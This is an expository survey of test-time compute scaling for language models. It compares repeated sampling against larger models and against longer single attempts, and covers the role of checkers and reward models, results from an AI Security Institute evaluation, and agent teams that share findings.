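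Early comparisons used programming tasks because unit tests can check the answers. *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) compared, for example, one program from a 70-billion-parameter model with five from a 13-billion-parameter model. With equal budgets, the smaller models gave gains of up to 15% across five tasks.

In the same year, Brown and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models given equal computation. The 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. They also compared prices on the 300 software-repair problems in SWE-bench Lite.

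| Model, at 2024 prices | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

This comparison used the benchmark's own tests to find a successful repair among the five, but a developer with a new bug often has no such tests.

In October 2026, Galanti and colleagues reported results for Qwen2.5-Coder models on four programming benchmarks. They ran each program on visible tests and chose the passing program with the highest average token log-probability. They then used separate hidden tests to determine whether it was correct. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns compare eight attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model with one by the 32-billion-parameter model on B200 chips.

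| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, eight attempts | Times faster | Times less energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6 | 89.4 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 35.1 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 67.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With eight attempts, the small model clearly beat one attempt by the large model on two benchmarks and was level with it on the others, including LiveCodeBench, where the lead was less than one problem out of 175. The small model's weights and cache took about 15 GB, compared with 66 GB for the large model, and the whole program's measured memory use was 21.6 GB, compared with 73.0 GB.

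Eight attempts by the small model require more arithmetic than one attempt by the large model, but the small model was still faster because the chip had far fewer weights to read. On LiveCodeBench, the reported cache sizes imply that the large model's answers were more than twice as long, which probably contributed to the unusually large speed difference there.

The result depends partly on whether the small model can find a right answer within a few attempts. On three benchmarks, models with 3 to 32 billion parameters all solved nearly the same share of problems within 50 attempts. But on LiveCodeBench, the smallest solved 30.3% and the largest 42.9%, and better selection can't close that gap.

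Good tests are also essential. Stroebl and colleagues showed that false positives limit what a weak model can achieve with more attempts. With 50 attempts on BigCodeBench, a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 53.5% accuracy when it had to write its own tests, compared with 67.9% when it used the supplied tests. The speed and energy figures don't include the time and energy needed to write and run such tests.

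The time taken also depends on the hardware. On two Apple computers, a 7-billion-parameter model needed two to four attempts to match one by a 14-billion-parameter model, and was 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast. A 3-billion-parameter model needed 16 attempts to match the largest model on LiveCodeBench, and took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long. Four attempts by a 27-billion-parameter model compressed from 55 GB to under 4 GB took longer than one by the original on an M3 Max chip, but less time on an M5 Pro.

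All these comparisons favour the small model because they give the large one only one attempt. When each model had eight attempts, the large model was ahead on three benchmarks and about level on HumanEval+. Repeated sampling from a small model is therefore most useful when memory is limited and the hardware would otherwise be idle.

### Needs and costs compared

The table uses the example with a 1,000-token prompt, 10,000-token answers and up to 16 samples. It shows computation relative to one sample, excluding the computation needed to run a checker.

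| Method | Needs | Computation | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | Only the language model | 1 | One answer |
| Parallel attempts with a checker | A checker and memory for 16 answers | 14.6 | At most the longest answer, plus checking |
| Stopping at the first accepted answer | A checker | 3.1 on problem A, 12.6 on problem B | All attempts made, one after another |
| Majority vote | Final answers that software can compare, and memory for 16 answers | 14.6 | The longest answer |
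| Best-of-n | A reward model and memory for 16 answers | 18.6 | The longest answer, plus scoring |

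## One long attempt or many: results by type of task

Sixteen answers of 10,000 tokens each use as many tokens as one answer of 160,000. Which works better depends on how much a single attempt improves with length and whether the user can recognise a correct answer among several.

### When splitting a budget pays

Let $p(b)$ be the chance that an attempt with a budget of $b$ tokens solves a given problem. One attempt with the whole budget $B$ succeeds with probability $p(B)$. If $k$ independent attempts share the budget equally, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p(B/k))^k$. Splitting is therefore better if

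$$p(B/k) \;>\; 1-\bigl(1-p(B)\bigr)^{1/k}$$

If a full-length attempt succeeds 60% of the time, ten attempts at a tenth of the length do equally well when each succeeds only 8.8% of the time. But if a problem takes more than a tenth of the budget to solve, $p(B/10)$ is 0 and splitting it ten ways always fails.

The low threshold of 8.8% applies only with a perfect checker. A user who can't tell which answers are correct has to pick one at random and succeeds with probability $p(B/k)$. Splitting helps that user only if shorter attempts are more accurate than longer ones.

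### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares one long attempt with many on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The study tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other five, it got no feedback. A model could submit many answers within one attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct. An attempt without a correct answer ended when the tokens ran out or when a judge model found that the tested model kept submitting the same answer.

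The team then calculated pass@k for a total budget split equally among one, two, five or ten attempts. The table shows the average for the six models at the largest budget, in per cent. The last column gives the total budget from which ten attempts did better than one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest budget (tokens) | One attempt | Ten attempts | Splitting pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
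| Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 10 million | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 30 million | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |

Splitting the token budget among several attempts helped most on HealthBench and HLE, where the models answered without tools. On the other three benchmarks, the models ran programs and built on earlier results, so each attempt needed far more tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, ten attempts at a problem beat one attempt with the same total number of tokens only when each of the ten had 900,000 to a million tokens.

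FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so its gain of 2.8 points amounts to two more successes among 72 combinations of model and task. Length mattered more there, as raising the limit for a single attempt from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 points on average, which implies a rise from about 51% to 62.5%. Using the ten million tokens for ten separate attempts instead raised success to 65.3%.

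All these gains depend on a checker. The institute had an answer key for HLE and physician-written rubrics for HealthBench, but a person who asks a new expert question or wants medical advice has neither. Developers are more likely to have tests for tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, where splitting gained only 2.8 and 6.3 points. Users would therefore find it hardest to benefit from splitting on the types of task where it gained the most.

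The HealthBench gain may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. HealthBench awards partial credit, and the pass mark was the median score of 0.38, so about half of all attempts pass by definition. The judge model's scores were also noisy. Compared with the consensus of two stronger judges, 17% were more than 0.2 too high and 18% were more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but they don't cancel in pass@10, where one inflated score is enough for a pass. If the errors were independent, ten answers that each deserved a score 0.2 below the pass mark would have an 84% chance of producing at least one pass. The errors clustered in particular conversations, so the real effect is smaller. On HLE, the judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, too few to explain a gain of 19 points.

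Two other features of the comparison favour splitting. A single attempt often left part of its token budget unused. Without feedback, 98% of HLE attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer. The ten attempts also mixed runs with and without feedback, which gives a slightly higher pass@10 than ten attempts at the average of the two success rates. However, the comparison may understate short attempts, because the team made them by cutting off long ones in its analysis, and a model told its limit might have used the tokens better.

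Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the newer model had the smaller gain in 13 of the 15 pairs of models, and on SWE-Bench Pro in 10 of 15. With six models, a pattern as strong as 13 of 15 in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so no single benchmark is conclusive. Part of the trend must come from newer models solving more tasks in one attempt, which leaves less to gain. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer tasks with ten short attempts than with one long one, which suggests that they also make better use of long attempts.

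Feedback can make a single attempt more like a series of attempts. On HLE, allowing further submissions after the first raised the success rate by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct. Someone with a reliable checker can therefore also use it within one long attempt.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can also get worse when it reasons for longer. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested this on three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced it with the word "Wait", so the model kept reasoning.

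The table shows the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics.

| Method | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 385 | 82.2% |
| Forced to continue | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| Forced to continue | about 16,000 | 70.3% |
| Vote over separate answers | about 16,000 | about 92% |

Accuracy also rose and then fell in the other combinations of model and benchmark. Voting needs no checker, so a user could get this gain in practice. The gain also fits the finding in *Think Deep, Think Fast* that voting beat repeated revision of one answer.

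Ghosal and colleagues found that the model's final answers became much more varied as the reasoning grew longer, and they conclude that the early improvement is an illusion caused by randomness. This is unconvincing, because accuracy rose by five points on about 1,320 questions, and a person who asks once benefits whatever the cause. Their theoretical model treats answers as points on a line, where a wider spread can bring some of them closer to a target. This doesn't fit mathematics problems, where a final answer close to the correct one is still wrong.

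The later decline may be due more to the word "Wait" than to long reasoning. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes forcing a model to continue from training it by reinforcement learning to reason for longer when it needs to. Models trained this way can exceed their earlier peak accuracy as their reasoning gets longer. With the "Wait" method, most of the apparent benefit of length comes from comparison with runs in which the software cut the reasoning short and accuracy fell. In the institute's results, large models also gained from longer attempts on hard problems.

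*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for longer attempts on such problems. Once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, each further one often takes exponentially more computation, so progress stalls at any practical compute budget. The argument is strongest for problems that no short attempt can solve. If a short attempt solves a problem 2% of the time, repeated sampling needs 50 attempts on average. It is an open question for each model and task whether one attempt 50 times as long would do better.

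More reasoning has mixed effects on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with reasoning switched on and off on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% and lowered its hallucination rate from 24.5% to 14.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy also rose, from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its hallucination rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%, presumably because it attempted more questions. When both rates rise, whether the extra reasoning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

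### Programs, proofs and other tasks with a scorer

Programming results depend heavily on whether extra attempts add to the budget or divide it. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 15.9% to 56% with 250 attempts, but each attempt had a full budget, so the total grew 250-fold. The institute kept the total fixed and tested models that already solved two thirds of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in one attempt. Repeated sampling can greatly help a weak model with software repairs, even though splitting a fixed budget does little for a strong one.

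Without tests, a programmer can still combine several chains of reasoning into one program. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (Wang, 2026) proposes averaging the logits from parallel chains to produce a single answer. This improved single-answer accuracy on hard LiveCodeBench problems by 8.3% for a 14-billion-parameter coding model and by 7.6% for Qwen3-8B.

Many engineering tasks are graded by a score, such as a program's speed, instead of pass or fail. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve long tasks of this kind, including optimising GPU code, designing a structure and formalising a mathematical proof. For each task, the researchers ran about 100 independent agents on Qwen3.8-27B. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could check its score at any time. The researchers then estimated the expected best score among $N$ agents.

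If scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best is $\mu+\sigma a_N$, where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal numbers. It is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Doubling the length of every attempt halves their number, so it pays only if

$$\mu_{\text{long}}-\mu_{\text{short}} \;>\; \sigma\,(a_{2N}-a_N)$$

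assuming that $\sigma$ stays the same. One long attempt has to beat the average short one by $0.56\sigma$ to match the best of two. Ten long attempts need an advantage of only $0.33\sigma$ to match the best of 20, because extra attempts add less when there are already many. Length therefore becomes relatively more attractive as the budget grows.

On one of the tasks, training a classifier for points in a network, $\sigma$ was 11.8 points. Running an agent for an extra six hours would have to add 6.7 points to beat running a second six-hour agent. The average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 between the sixth and twelfth hours, so running more agents was clearly better. This comparison covers one task and one model, and other agents may stay productive for longer.

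Independent attempts soon stopped adding much. Across the tasks, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 agents achieved. The limits were clearest on the proof task, where agents had to formalise part of a theorem by Lennart Carleson. A single agent scored 3.5 out of 100 on average and the best of 100 scored 19.0, while the best of five attempts by a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored 47.9. A proof checker makes it safe to try many times, but a long proof needs many correct parts in the same attempt, and lemmas from separate attempts don't combine automatically.

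### Writing, advice and other tasks without a reliable checker

For open-ended writing, the hard part is choosing among the drafts. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) drew 64 candidates for writing tasks such as reviews, news and tweets in the style of a particular person, and measured quality by word overlap with a reference text. On nine datasets, the best of four general reward models for each dataset captured between −5% and 23% of the possible gain from a single draft to the best of the 64, with a median of 4%. On three of the datasets, the draft it chose was no better than a single draft. These percentages understate how useful a scorer could be to readers, because the paper counts the draft closest to the reference text as the best, and another may be just as good. But they are low even though the reward model was picked for its success on each dataset.

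Professional advice is hard to score for another reason. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal and other professional work, points out that an answer can be fluent and well cited but still wrong for the question, for example because it relies on a medical guideline that newer evidence has superseded. The text alone doesn't show this, so a scorer that reads only the answers could easily score an outdated one above a current one.

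Agents that carry out tasks on a computer raise the same difficulty, because a run can look successful when it isn't. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined the scores that a language model gave to 180 runs on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each task had five runs, including at least one success and one failure. The median gap between the scores of competing runs was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02. With gaps this small, a slight scoring error can change which run the user gets.

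More candidates also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) chose among ten runs for each of 113 tasks on Android phones. Its best scorer judged individual runs correctly 88% of the time, but errors accumulated when it compared many runs. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which gave agents a second attempt, likewise concludes that the remaining room for improvement is in choosing between attempts rather than generating them.

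### Agents that share their findings

Independent sampling wastes any discovery made in an unsuccessful attempt. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents share discoveries. Identical agents worked on the same task with no assigned roles and posted results, failures and measured scores to a common log. Their instructions were to start with different approaches and to adopt another agent's only if it was clearly better.

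The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The researchers ran 25 games with Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily. The table shows the percentage of trials in which at least one agent completed the whole game.

| Agents | Independent | Communicating | Independent agents needed to match |
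|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 33 |

Teams of three that communicated thus did as well as about four times as many independent agents, and teams of five did as well as almost seven times as many. However, the success rates are very low, and the gain comes from a few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games. In one of these, they succeeded in 65% of trials, while 64 independent agents had all failed. On average, teams got further than the best independent agent in 18 games and less far in seven.

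The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But to match the teams' success rate, independent agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five.

The researchers also compared one long attempt, independent agents and a team of communicating agents on two games where communication helps, giving each setup the same total number of moves. In one game, a single agent with five times the moves never finished, at least one of five independent agents finished about 8% of the time, and the team of five finished 15% of the time.

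Independent agents did better than teams when each agent had less than about 400,000 output tokens. Teams spend some of their effort on coordination. When five communicating agents shared the moves normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent with all of those moves.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task requires $m$ discoveries in a fixed order, and agent $i$ needs time $X_{ij}$ to make discovery $j$. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has made all the discoveries alone. In a team, everyone moves on as soon as anyone makes the next discovery. The two finishing times are

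$$T_{\text{independent}}=\min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i X_{ij}$$

The team never takes longer than the fastest independent agent. Suppose a task requires five discoveries, each taking one agent an hour on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times. A single agent then needs five hours on average, the fastest of five independent agents needs about 2.7 hours, and a team of five needs one hour.

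The model assumes that agents can tell a real discovery from a false one and share it at no cost. If the task has only one step to check, $m$ is 1 and the two times are equal. This may be why communication didn't help on Terminal-Bench, where the official tests run only after the agents finish. There, single attempts succeeded 52.5% of the time, two independent agents 62.4% and a team of two 60.7%. The pairs differ by only one or two of 89 tasks, and the independent pair had an advantage because the tests could be used to pick the better of its two results. The model also assumes that agents keep exploring different ideas, since five agents that all follow the same lead make progress no faster than one.

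When agents share their work, one agent's success makes success by the others more likely, so their attempts are not independent, as $1-(1-p)^k$ assumes. The formula still applies to separate teams if each team counts as one attempt. On a task about packing shapes into a rectangle, the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945 in three hours, while the best of 60 independent agents scored 0.883 with the same total agent time. The better of two teams of four scored 0.910 with up to 72 hours. The researchers suspect that the longer runs scored below 0.945 because there were so few of them, which suggests that repeated sampling is still useful when each attempt is made by a team.

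Wang and colleagues tested this combination on their twelve long tasks. They formed teams of ten agents that shared a forum, ran ten teams per task and took the best result. The best team result beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and the average improvement was 27%. Without the proof task, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8, the average improvement is 12%. Each best-of-ten score comes from a single set of ten teams, so it could easily differ in a repeat.

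On all four tasks where the researchers tried a team of 100 agents, the best of ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. Average scores also fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Splitting the 100 agents into ten separate teams gives ten chances of an unusually good result instead of one.

*Ask on Demand* (2026) reduces communication overhead by letting agents ask each other for help only when they need specific information. In groups of five, seven and nine, these agents did better than independent ones on two benchmarks of everyday app and shopping tasks. On the shopping tasks, groups of seven and nine also used 7–8% fewer tokens in total than independent agents, even though they communicated.
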